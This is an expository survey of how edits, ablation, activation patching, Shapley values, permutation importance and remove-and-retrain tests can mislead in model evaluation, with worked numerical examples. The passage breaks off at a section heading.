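# The Validity of Synthetic Edits in Model Evaluation

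## What an edit changes besides its target

A machine-learning model is a large set of numbers adjusted during training until the model's outputs fit a body of examples. Nobody writes down the reasons for those outputs, so researchers who want to explain one usually have to experiment on the model. In a common experiment, called an edit, the evaluator changes one thing in the model's input or internal state, runs the model again, and attributes any difference in output to that change.

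Comparing existing examples is easier than editing them but can mislead. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a reward model gives lower scores to texts because their sentiment is negative, but the negative texts in the dataset also contain more typos. The typos will then contribute to the difference in average scores between negative and positive texts. Changing only the sentiment of a single text would remove this confusion. Input edits also work on commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. This is one reason Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, removed objects from photographs to learn which ones most affect a model's description of a scene.

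The trouble is the "nothing else". Real edits nearly always change something besides their target, and the model may be responding to that.

### Four edits

Evaluators remove objects from photographs with an inpainting model, a generative model that fills the hole with plausible background. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which the model Qwen3.5-9B judged whether a photo supports a written statement, contradicts it or does neither. Removing one object changed the model's answer in 9.4% of 500 cases. When the same editor processed the same 500 images with instructions to preserve everything, 3.6% of the answers still changed. These rates rose to 13.8% and 8.0% when the model reasoned in writing before answering.

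Text edits can change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to their target, even though the evaluator can see every word that changed. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.9% of the answers changed. Paraphrasing a sentence without changing the gender changed 14.1%, so the first figure doesn't show gender bias by itself.

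The other two edits happen inside the model. As a neural network processes an input, it computes intermediate values called activations. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation, often with zero or the component's average over a dataset. For example, given a text that mentions John and Mary going shopping together and then breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", a language model should predict "Mary". Researchers can ablate one attention head, a component that moves information between word positions, and check whether "Mary" becomes less likely.

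Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it took when the model processed another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves its activations, and then pastes one of them into a run on the Colosseum sentence. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts patching as one type of ablation, while granting that "ablation" normally suggests deleting a value and "patching" suggests substituting one.

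Edits are also used to test attribution methods. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) defines an attribution method as one that scores each part of a model's input, such as each pixel, by how much it mattered to the output. To test a method, evaluators remove the top-scoring pixels and see how fast the model's output falls, but they have to put something in place of those pixels. Picard and colleagues ranked more than 15 attribution methods on one image classifier and found that the ranking depended heavily on whether they filled the gaps with zeros, noise, an average or something else.

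### Intended effect and artifact

What the evaluator measures is a sum:

observed response = intended effect + artifact

The intended effect is the part of the response caused by the property the evaluator meant to change. The artifact is the part caused by anything else the edit did. Reber and colleagues write this out for text. Let $R$ be the score that the reward model gives, $y$ the original text, $\tilde{y}$ the rewrite that the evaluator actually has, and $y^*$ the perfect rewrite, which differs from $y$ in the target property alone. Then

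$$R(\tilde{y}) - R(y) = [R(y^*) - R(y)] + [R(\tilde{y}) - R(y^*)]$$

The first bracket is the intended effect and the second is the artifact. The evaluator can compute the left side but neither bracket on the right, because both contain $y^*$, which nobody has. A drop of 10 points could therefore be an intended effect of 10 points with no artifact, 2 points with an artifact of 8, or 15 points with an artifact of 5 in the opposite direction.

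For example, the reward model gave a score of −7.6 to one of their film reviews, which began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". The researchers asked the language model GPT-4o to make the review start with a consonant and change nothing else. The score rose to −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling. When the researchers had it restore the opening vowel, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6, so the opening letter accounted for none of the two-point rise.

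A bigger sample would not have removed this bias. Averaging over thousands of reviews cancels random error, but GPT-4o corrects typos nearly every time, so when only one side of the comparison has typos, the corrections consistently bias the result in the same direction.

Subtracting an artifact measured elsewhere requires two assumptions. In the photo experiment, the subtraction would attribute 9.4 − 3.6 = 5.8 percentage points to the missing object. This is valid only if the editor does the same incidental damage when it preserves a picture as when it fills a hole, and it may well do more when it fills a hole. The damage must also affect the model equally whether or not the object is there. Reber and colleagues state assumptions of this sort as conditions of their method.

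### Three ways an edit goes wrong

**The edit moves the input outside the training distribution**, the population of inputs from which a model's training examples come. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the usual procedure for picking a model. It searches for a function with low average error on examples from that distribution, then checks the result on fresh examples from the same distribution. Neither step tests the model on unfamiliar inputs. Similarly, many smooth curves can fit a set of dots between 0 and 10 on the horizontal axis equally well and still take any value at 50. In image recognition, medical imaging and language processing, among other fields, D'Amour and colleagues found that models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start off training,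 did equally well on the standard test but diverged on inputs of a different kind. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats it as true by definition that training leaves behavior on unfamiliar inputs undetermined, because the training objective measures error only on familiar data.

A model's output on a strange input is not pure noise, because the model's design and training procedure shape it, but the model did not learn it from the data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a clear example. Suppose someone trains the language model BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then measures a word's importance by replacing it with the placeholder token that stands for a hidden word. Every importance score depends on the model's output for the placeholder. No example in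 the sentiment data paired the placeholder with a label, so that output comes largely from the model's starting point and the settings of the training run.

The same holds inside the model, where later layers have learned to process natural activations, the ones that ordinary inputs produce. An edit can produce an unnatural activation even when every part of it comes from a natural one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of a point at the disc's right edge with the second coordinate of a point at its top edge gives a point $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, outside the disc.

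**An edit can look natural and still change something besides its target.** GPT-4o's spelling corrections are an example. A test for strange inputs would not catch them, because the corrected review is more ordinary English than the original. Image editors make similar changes, so *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) checks each edited picture for changed pixels outside the target region, after correcting for small shifts of the whole image. Human inspection is of limited help when it covers only the target. Wen and colleagues had fourteen annotators confirm that the target objects were gone, which is a good check on removal but gives little evidence of what else was removed. In their own illustration, a television disappears from a room along with a pink LED light. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the evaluator counts the light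 as part of the television, and many cases require a similar judgment.

**The edit removes the target incompletely.** This fault usually hides an effect, whereas the other two tend to create a false one. Because the property has only partly changed, the intended effect comes out too small, and a model can appear unaffected by something it relies on. In images, the usual leftovers are shadows and reflections. *OmniEraser* (2025) describes them as a persistent weakness of inpainting, and *DORS* (2026), a more recent removal method, still lists both among its failures. For video, *BeyondMasks* (2026) adds dust trails, steam and disturbed water, which can outlast the object.

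Edited text may reveal even more about the original attribute than edited images do. *TaCo* (2023) trained a classifier to predict gender from about 400,000 short biographies. It was 99% accurate on the full texts and still 90% accurate when retrained on texts without the explicit gender words. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) reports a weaker trace. After every name and pronoun was changed to a female one, models guessed the applicant's gender with 63% accuracy, which fell to 60% when the most telling words were also masked. Some clues are words that an editor would be unlikely to delete. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examines anonymised German résumés written by language models, and in ChatGPT's résumés the word most often selected as a predictor of gender was "Muttersprache" (mother tongue). These results show that information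 about gender survives the edit, but not that the model under evaluation uses it, because a classifier trained to find gender will pick up traces that another model may ignore.

Ablating one component of a model can change what another does. In the sentence about John and Mary, when researchers ablate a head that supplies the name, a backup head that normally does little takes over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups made up for about 70% of the loss, so the ablation revealed only about 30% of the component's contribution.

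| Edit | Leaves the training distribution | Off-target change that looks natural | Incomplete removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainted photo | Smears or odd textures in the filled area | A neighbouring object or the lighting changes too | Shadow or reflection stays |
| Reworded prompt | Placeholder tokens, broken grammar | Spelling, tone or length changes too | Other words still give the property away |
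| Ablated component | A zero where the component never outputs zero | Other facts that the component carried disappear too | A backup component takes over |
| Patched activation | The pasted value does not fit the rest of the run | The two inputs differed in more than one respect | Another component still holds the original fact |

The ablation row shows why Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching. An activation in the Colosseum example may record that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating it disturbs all of these, while patching from the Louvre sentence changes only the landmark. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, lists two weaknesses of patching: the pasted value may be incompatible with its new context, and several redundant circuits may do the same work. Liu and Chen (2026)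 also warn in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* that a patch can produce the expected answer by a route the model never uses on ordinary inputs.

### Compound treatments

Researchers in medicine and statistics faced the same difficulty long before anyone edited prompts. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use the example of surgery. Different surgeons get different results, so surgery by one is a different treatment from surgery by another, and "the effect of surgery" is not a single quantity. If $Y(a, k)$ is a patient's outcome under treatment $a$ delivered in version $k$, one can speak of the effect of $a$ without naming the version only if $Y(a, k) = Y(a, k')$ for every pair of versions. This condition is called treatment variation irrelevance. *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) uses the term "compound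 treatment" for interventions that can be carried out in many ways, such as "prevention of obesity".

Yang and colleagues argue that every prompt edit is a compound treatment, meaning that it changes several things at once. A prompt can convey a patient's gender only through its wording. An evaluator might swap the pronouns or add a line that states the gender, and each edit also changes the vocabulary, sentence structure and word statistics in its own way. If the model responds to those changes too, "the effect of gender on the diagnosis" has no single value until the evaluator specifies the wording.

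Not everyone accepts that such effects are ill-defined. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* considers the objection that two ways of reaching the same body mass index may lead to different mortality. It replies that body mass index is only a coarse proxy for obesity, and that the effect of obesity can be well defined even if obesity itself is hard to measure. On that view, the effect of gender on a model's diagnosis is well defined however the prompt is worded, and the evaluator's problem is how to measure it. Either view has much the same practical consequence for a single edited prompt, because the result applies only to that wording until other wordings give a similar one.

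Sometimes the average over versions is what one wants. VanderWeele and Hernan point out that a patient who cannot choose the surgeon should care about results averaged over surgeons. Similarly, a hospital whose doctors all write their notes differently should care about a diagnostic model's results averaged over those writing styles.

### Five responses

Researchers have responded to these problems in five ways, and some of their disagreement comes from asking different questions. Some test the model as it is, even on unnatural inputs, because they want to know what this model computes. Hase and colleagues concede that, for a single trained model, the edit undoubtedly caused the change in output. Others delete the suspect features from all the data and train new models on what remains, as in ROAR (remove and retrain), which shows how much information about the right answer the data still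 contain. Hase and colleagues prefer to train the model on inputs with random parts missing, so that later deletions resemble its training inputs, and then study what that model computes. Evaluators who care about how a model behaves in ordinary use often try to make the edit realistic, with better inpainting or with replacement activations close to natural ones. Others accept an imperfect edit and compare it with control edits, such as paraphrases that leave the patient's gender unchanged, to see whether the target property matters more in ordinary use than the side effects do.

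## Testing the model as it is, unnatural inputs included

A trained model gives an output for every input of the right format, including inputs that could never occur. Some evaluators see no problem with using the outputs for these impossible inputs. They are needed to separate the effects of two features that always occur together, just as a randomised trial has to give a drug to people whose doctors would not have prescribed it. The most careful defence of this view concerns Shapley values, a popular attribution method for models that take rows of named features such as age and income.

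### Two ways to drop a feature

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a model, the players are the input features, and the winnings are the gap between the model's output for one input $x$ and its average output. Each feature's share is the change in output when it joins the features already known, averaged over every order in which the features could join. For a model $f$ with $d$ features, feature $i$ receives

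$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $S$ is a set of known features, and $v(S)$ is the output when only those are known. Most models can't run with features missing, so the evaluator has to supply replacement values for the rest and average the outputs. There are two main ways to do it:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

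In both formulas, $x_S$ holds the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ is a random draw of the others. The interventional version, on the left, draws them from the whole dataset, while the conditional version draws them only from cases that share the known values. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the example of age and having a driving licence. If the known age is 14, the interventional version assigns a licence at the rate of the whole population, while the conditional version never assigns one.

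SHAP is the software that made Shapley values popular. Its developers originally wanted to use the conditional average, but it was hard to compute, so they used the interventional average as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the interventional average is the correct one to use, rather than the conditional one.

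Their argument separates a feature of a person from the number that someone types into the model. The person's age may be tangled up with income and marital status, but the model's output depends only on the typed numbers, and an evaluator can change one of those without changing the person. Causal theory writes $do(X_S = x_S)$ for setting variables to given values, as opposed to finding them there. Setting some inputs breaks their correlation with the others, which keep their usual joint distribution, so

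$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

This is the interventional version. The conditional version mixes in the effects of other features. If tall people tend to be heavy, looking only at tall people also changes the distribution of weight, so some of the change in output is due to weight. The argument relies only on the fact that the inputs cause the model's output, so it doesn't require knowing what causes what in the outside world.

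Janzing and colleagues also ran a numerical test on linear models, in which they defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Interventional values matched this better than conditional values on both simulated data and smartphone sensor readings. This is weak evidence for interventional values, because that definition already ignores correlations between features.

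### Two models that agree on all the data

Suppose the data have two features that are always equal, $x_1 = x_2$, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Model A computes $x_1$, and model B computes $11x_1 - 10x_2$. The two models give the same output on every real case, so no test on real data could distinguish them.

Now explain their output at $(1,1)$, which is 1 in both cases, against an average of 0.5. With two features the Shapley formula reduces to

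$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

and likewise for $\phi_2$. The values of $v$ are:

| Known features | A, interventional | B, interventional | A or B, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.5 | −4.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values** $(\phi_1, \phi_2)$ | **(0.5, 0)** | **(5.5, −5)** | **(0.25, 0.25)** |

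The 6 is the average of B's outputs at $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, which are 1 and 11. The −4.5 is the average of its outputs at $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$, which are 1 and −10.

The interventional values correctly show that A ignores $x_2$ and that B has two large terms that offset each other. This difference would matter if $x_2$ came from a sensor that got stuck at 0, because A would still output 1 but B would output 11. The difference doesn't show up in the conditional values, which are the same for both models. They also give half the credit in model A to $x_2$, which A never uses. Janzing and colleagues use this example to argue against conditional values.

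But B's values of 5.5 and −5 depend entirely on the outputs 11 and −10, which B never produces on real data. Suppose B scores loan applicants. An applicant told that $x_2$ lowered their score by five points would find no one whose score differs from theirs by more than one. The data didn't determine those outputs either. Every model of the form $w x_1 + (1-w)x_2$ fits the data perfectly, so $w$ depends on the starting point and settings of the training run. Hase and colleagues make the same complaint about placeholder tokens. The conditional values avoid both problems because they describe only what A and B do on inputs that occur.

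Something similar happens with real features. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. According to the interventional values, the network relied more on marital status than on "relationship", a feature with values such as "husband". The conditional values gave the two features equal credit because they are closely correlated. But the interventional calculation included inputs describing people who were both "never married" and "husband".

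### The case against unnatural inputs

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, generalise the two-model example. Correlated data obey constraints, here $x_1 - x_2 = 0$, and the inputs that satisfy them form the data manifold. Model B is model A plus $10(x_1 - x_2)$. Adding any multiple of a constraint to a model changes its interventional values but not its output on the data. Frye and colleagues think that models that behave the same on real data should have the same explanation.

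They also showed that a developer could exploit the difference. They further trained a network that predicts income from census data, adding a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, yet its interventional value for sex was zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks. A defender of interventional values can accept the zero, since the network may have stopped using the sex entry and started inferring sex from the other features. Neither formula can determine whether this counts as discrimination by sex, which is a legal and moral question.

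*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes a second kind of manipulation, which is harder to excuse. The model first checks whether an input looks like real data. If it does, the model decides by race alone. If it looks like an evaluator's splice of two people's records, the model uses an irrelevant feature. When the attack was repeated with records of 6,172 criminal defendants from Florida, the interventional values ranked an irrelevant feature first for more defendants than they ranked race first. Those values describe the function accurately, but they would mislead an auditor who wanted to know how it treats defendants.

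Interventional values can also go wrong without any bad intent. Frye and colleagues built a dataset of 20 features that normally all sit near 0 or all near 1. In the outliers, the first five features sat near the opposite value from the rest. A model learned to identify the outliers with 100% accuracy, so the researchers counted an explanation as correct if those five features got the most credit. Between a quarter and two-thirds of the interventional explanations failed, depending on the noise in the data, while far fewer conditional ones did. The interventional explanations failed because the model detects mismatched features, and splicing two cases creates such mismatches. This test defines the correct answer by how the data arose rather than how the model computes, which is the reverse of the weakness in Janzing and colleagues' test.

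### Permutation and extrapolation

The same dispute arose over an older and simpler method. Permutation importance shuffles one column of the data and measures how much worse the model's predictions become:

$$\text{VI}_j = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big[L\big(y_n, f(x_n^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_n, f(x_n)\big)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the prediction error, $y_n$ is the right answer for case $n$, and $x_n^{\pi,j}$ is that case with a shuffled value of feature $j$. In the two-model example, with squared error averaged over cases, shuffling gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ importances of 0.5 and 0 in model A, and 60.5 and 50 in model B.

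In *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) object that shuffling a feature's values makes the model extrapolate, or predict in regions with little or no data. For example, if a model's features include sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces records of pregnant men.

They tested the effect on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, and the first five features each had a weight of 1. When all the features were independent, the importance rankings of a random forest, a neural network and a linear model agreed with the weights. When the researchers gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ a correlation of 0.9, shuffling placed those two above the other three features with weight 1 in the forest and the network, and often above a feature with weight 1.2. The linear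 model's ranking stayed correct.

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and each tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases that fall in the same box as the new input. In an empty corner of the feature space, that box has to extend far enough to include distant training cases. Shuffling a feature that has no effect on the outcome can then change the prediction a lot. Neural networks' predictions in the empty corners instead vary widely from one training run to the next. A linear model follows the same plane everywhere, so extrapolation does no harm when the true relationship is also a plane, as in this simulation.

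That protection disappears when a regression multiplies features together. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted such a regression to Boston house prices, on a scale where the average house is worth about 22.5. It predicted well on houses it had not seen, but for one house with a market value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, the software gave the property-tax feature a Shapley value of 448. The calculation used spliced houses, and the regression predicted a price of about −1,000 for one of them.

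Someone who cares about the function can reasonably reply that the regression does output −1,000 there, and that a bank should know this before it relies on the model. But this is a finding about the model's behavior on impossible houses, and the software presents it as the reason for one real prediction.

### Replies on behalf of intervention

Rozenfeld argues that the conditional version treats correlation as causation. With two features, the conditional values are the average of the values under two causal assumptions. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, model A's values are $(0.5, 0)$, and if $x_2$ causes $x_1$, they are $(0, 0.5)$. Their average is the $(0.25, 0.25)$ in the table, although both assumptions could be false. This is a good objection to interpreting conditional values causally, but Frye and colleagues interpret them as measuring how the model depends on the information each feature carries.

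Rozenfeld regards extrapolation as a practical problem, caused by sparse data or by models that extrapolate badly, and thinks analysts can often fix it at least partly. That may be true when a combination of inputs is rare, but in the two-model example more data of the same kind would not help, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ never differ.

The conditional version depends on a distribution that is usually unknown, so analysts have to estimate it, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes. Bad estimates can cancel the benefit of using this version. In *MotionBench-XAI*, Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026) built artificial movement data for which they could calculate both replacement values exactly, and compared ten attribution methods. Using generative models to fill in the missing parts from the visible ones improved the explanations only when those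 models were accurate.

The conditional version can also be manipulated. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that it still depends on how the model treats rare inputs. For an unusual applicant, the average is taken over similar applicants, who are also unusual, and a developer can change how the model treats them with little effect on its overall accuracy. They altered an income model in this way while keeping over 99% of its test predictions the same. The interventional value for sex turned negative, and two estimates of the conditional value fell by more than half. For one of those estimates, however, they had tampered with a helper model used to compute the explanation. An honest auditor would train that helper model independently.

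### Compromises

Taufiq and colleagues propose to intervene but discard the results that look unreal. Their method, ManifoldShap, uses

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in Z\big]$$

where $Z$ is a region that contains most of the data. In practice, an evaluator splices inputs as usual and drops those that a trained detector classifies as unlike the data.

The researchers tested ManifoldShap on a model that used only $x_1$, which had a correlation of 0.85 with $x_2$. The interventional values never ranked $x_2$ first, while ManifoldShap did in 4% of cases and the conditional values did in more than 30%. They then changed the model's behavior only outside a region meant to hold 99.9% of the data. After this change, the interventional values ranked $x_2$ first in more than half of the cases, against about 10% for ManifoldShap. A larger region $Z$ moves ManifoldShap's results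 towards the interventional values, and a smaller one gives more protection against manipulation.

This compromise works only if the two features sometimes differ. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, the detector rejects every splice except $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so ManifoldShap gives $(0.25, 0.25)$ for both A and B, as the conditional version does.

Yeh and colleagues instead multiply the model's output by the probability density of the input, so outputs on improbable inputs count for little. In their census experiment, the value for sex barely changed after the manipulation. Taufiq and colleagues point out that the method explains this product rather than the model. If the model is $e^{x_1^2/2}$ and the features are independent standard normal variables, the $x_1$ terms cancel in the product, so the only feature the model uses gets no credit.

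The corresponding compromise for permutation importance is to restrict the shuffling. Borgonovo and colleagues convert each feature to a bell-shaped scale and predict it from the other features. They then shuffle only the prediction errors and convert the results back. In the Boston regression, this reduced the importance of a zoning feature from about 220 to 0.72. A second restricted method, with a similar theoretical guarantee, reduced it to 54. Both results suggest that extrapolation had inflated the original figure, but by very different amounts. The random forest's scores changed much less.

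Restricted shuffling also changes what the score means, because it now measures only what a feature adds to the others. In the simulation by Hooker and Mentch, Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that the correct restricted importance of $x_1$ falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when its correlation with $x_2$ rises from 0 to 0.9, though its weight in the formula is the same. In the two-model example, both features would score zero in both models, because each perfectly predicts the other. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) criticises conditional shuffling because it can make an important feature look unimportant.

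An analyst can preserve some correlations and break others. *xplainfi* (2026), a software package, includes a method that lets the analyst choose which features the shuffled feature must stay consistent with. For example, an analyst could keep licences consistent with age while breaking their link with income. *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for whether extrapolation has inflated a permutation score, so analysts can keep ordinary shuffling where it does no harm.

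Another option is to group features that always move together. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ count as one player, the pair receives 0.5 from both formulas in both models, so the disagreement disappears. However, the result no longer shows which of the two features the model uses. Papillon and colleagues found that the choice of groups affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of replacement values did.

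### The function or its behavior on real data

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the two versions as answers to different questions. The interventional version is about what happens to the output when someone forces a feature to a given value, and the conditional version is about what we can infer about the output from a feature's observed value. Papillon and colleagues therefore score each method against the exact answer to its own question, and where possible they also score every method against the conditional answer.

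The remaining disagreement is over which question is worth asking. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, Li and Ting (2025) define a valid attribution as one that the data distribution supports. Their method uses only a model's recorded predictions on real cases, so it could not distinguish A from B. They grant that Shapley sampling serves a different purpose, understanding the model across all possible inputs, but they see little practical use in that.

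This argument seems too quick, because sensors fail, populations change and people tamper with inputs, so a deployed model may well receive combinations that its training data lacked. D'Amour and colleagues' models are real examples of pairs like A and B, since they tied on the standard test and diverged on other inputs. An engineer choosing between such models needs to know about the function, but a loan applicant who asks why the bank turned them down has little use for the model's output on a combination of traits that no person could have.

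Users of these tools often make the choice without noticing. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program, default to the interventional version, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls the conditional version standard. Users are unlikely to discover the mismatch from their own results. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed explanations from eight versions of Shapley values to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, over 3,735 case reviews. None of the versions made the participants' decisions more accurate, but the explanations made the participants more confident.

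## Retraining the model after removing features

A deletion test, which removes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest, can mislead because classifiers rarely see photographs full of grey holes during training. They may fail on such pictures whichever pixels are missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which trains new models on the damaged pictures so that the holes are no longer unfamiliar. (The lead author is Sara Hooker, a different person from the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.)

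Hooker and colleagues argue that the value that replaces a removed feature is uninformative only to a model that has learned to treat it that way, which requires training on images that contain it. A grey patch looks like missing information to a person, but a classifier processes grey like any other color and could use the patch as evidence for fog or asphalt.

### The procedure

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
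2. Use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every image, in the training set as well as the test set.
3. In each image, replace the top-ranked fraction of pixels with the mean value of each color channel. The researchers used fractions of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%.
4. Train a new classifier of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
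5. Repeat step 4 five times and average the results, because training runs differ slightly.
6. Do the same with two rankings that don't depend on the model. One is random. The other comes from a Sobel filter, a fixed formula that gives high scores to pixels at edges.

Accuracy should fall further with a better attribution method. A method with access to the trained model's weights should at least beat the two rankings that don't use them.

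### An artificial example

The researchers first tried this on artificial data for which they knew the right ranking. Each example had a label and 16 features, $x_1$ to $x_{16}$:

$$x_i = 0.1\,a_i z + d_i\,\eta + 0.1\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $z$, $\eta$ and $\epsilon_i$ are drawn from a standard normal distribution anew for each example, while $a_i$ and $d_i$ are constants. The label indicates whether $z$ is positive. Only $a_1$ to $a_4$ are nonzero, so only the first four features depend on $z$. All 16 features contain the shared noise $\eta$, which is roughly ten times as strong as the signal.

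The researchers fitted a linear model and removed the features in the correct order of importance, in random order, and in the reverse of the correct order. The reverse order is the worst possible ranking because it removes the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly under this order, so the worst ranking would have scored well on the deletion test, as if it had found important features. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and only informative ones were left to remove.

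A smaller example with three features shows why. Let

$$x_1 = 0.2z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = 0.1z + \eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta$$

On its own, $x_3$ is useless for predicting the label, but a model can use it to cancel the noise, because $5(x_1 - x_3) = z$. If an evaluator replaces $x_3$ with its mean, 0, this model computes $5x_1 = z + 5\eta$. Its accuracy drops from 100% to about 56%, because the noise often gives the result the opposite sign to $z$. A model retrained without $x_3$ can still be 100% accurate by computing $10(x_1 - x_2)$, which also equals $z$.

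The deletion test's result is not obviously wrong here. The original model did depend on $x_3$, and someone who shares Janzing and colleagues' view would want to know that. The reversed ranking is the worst possible only if a feature's importance means how much information it carries about the label, which is how Hooker and colleagues use the word.

### ImageNet with a tenth of its pixels

For the main experiment, the researchers used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and three collections of photographs: ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training images; Food 101; and Birdsnap, which contains bird species. They compared 18 ways of ranking pixels. For each ranking and each of the five fractions, they made one version of the collection without the top-ranked pixels and another with only those pixels. This produced 18 × 5 × 2 = 180 altered versions of each collection, or 540 in all. They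 trained a network five times on each version, for a total of about 2,700 trained networks.

The network classified 76.68% of clean ImageNet images correctly. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels without retraining the network, accuracy fell to 0.5%. Networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%.

Retraining recovered 63 of the 76 points of accuracy lost, so most of the original drop came from the images being unfamiliar to the network, not from missing information. Neighboring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so a scattered tenth of them still gives a rough copy of the whole picture, but the original network hadn't been trained on such copies. The remaining loss of 13 points is an upper limit on the effect of the missing information, since better training might recover more. It doesn't measure how much the original network relied on the missing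 pixels.

The same damage reduced the accuracy of retrained networks from 84.54% to 68.37% on Food 101 and from 66.65% to 38.12% on Birdsnap, where telling similar species apart probably takes finer detail.

### Which methods beat a random ranking

Three of the attribution methods were basic ones. The gradient measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients at 25 steps between a black image and the real one. Guided backpropagation computes a modified gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. With 90% of ImageNet pixels removed in the order given by these methods, retrained networks scored 66.75%, 68.20% and 70.38%, respectively. Random removal lowered the score further, to 63.53%, so the three methods were worse than chance at finding the pixels that a new network needs. Removing pixels in the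 order given by the edge filter also lowered the score more than these methods did, to 65.94%.

Without retraining, all three had seemed to work, because accuracy fell steeply whichever method chose the pixels. It fell steeply for random pixels too.

Hooker and colleagues describe the basic methods as worse than random on every dataset and at every fraction of pixels removed. But in their full results, guided backpropagation beat the random ranking by 0.4 to 1.6 points on all three datasets when 10% of the pixels were removed.

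SmoothGrad is meant to improve a basic method by averaging its scores over 15 noisy copies of the image. People often prefer its heatmaps because they look less speckled, but the averaging did not help in this test. On Birdsnap, networks retrained without the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest still reached 65.02% accuracy, compared with 66.65% on untouched photographs.

Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance across the noisy copies. Applied to plain gradients on ImageNet, they lowered accuracy to 11.09% and 10.41%. This similarity is expected, because a variance equals the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, and for many images the mean was small.

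The researchers could not explain why these two methods work so well. In the example images, both appeared to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image. Squaring a single set of scores, without the noisy copies, did only slightly better than random.

### Keeping the top pixels instead

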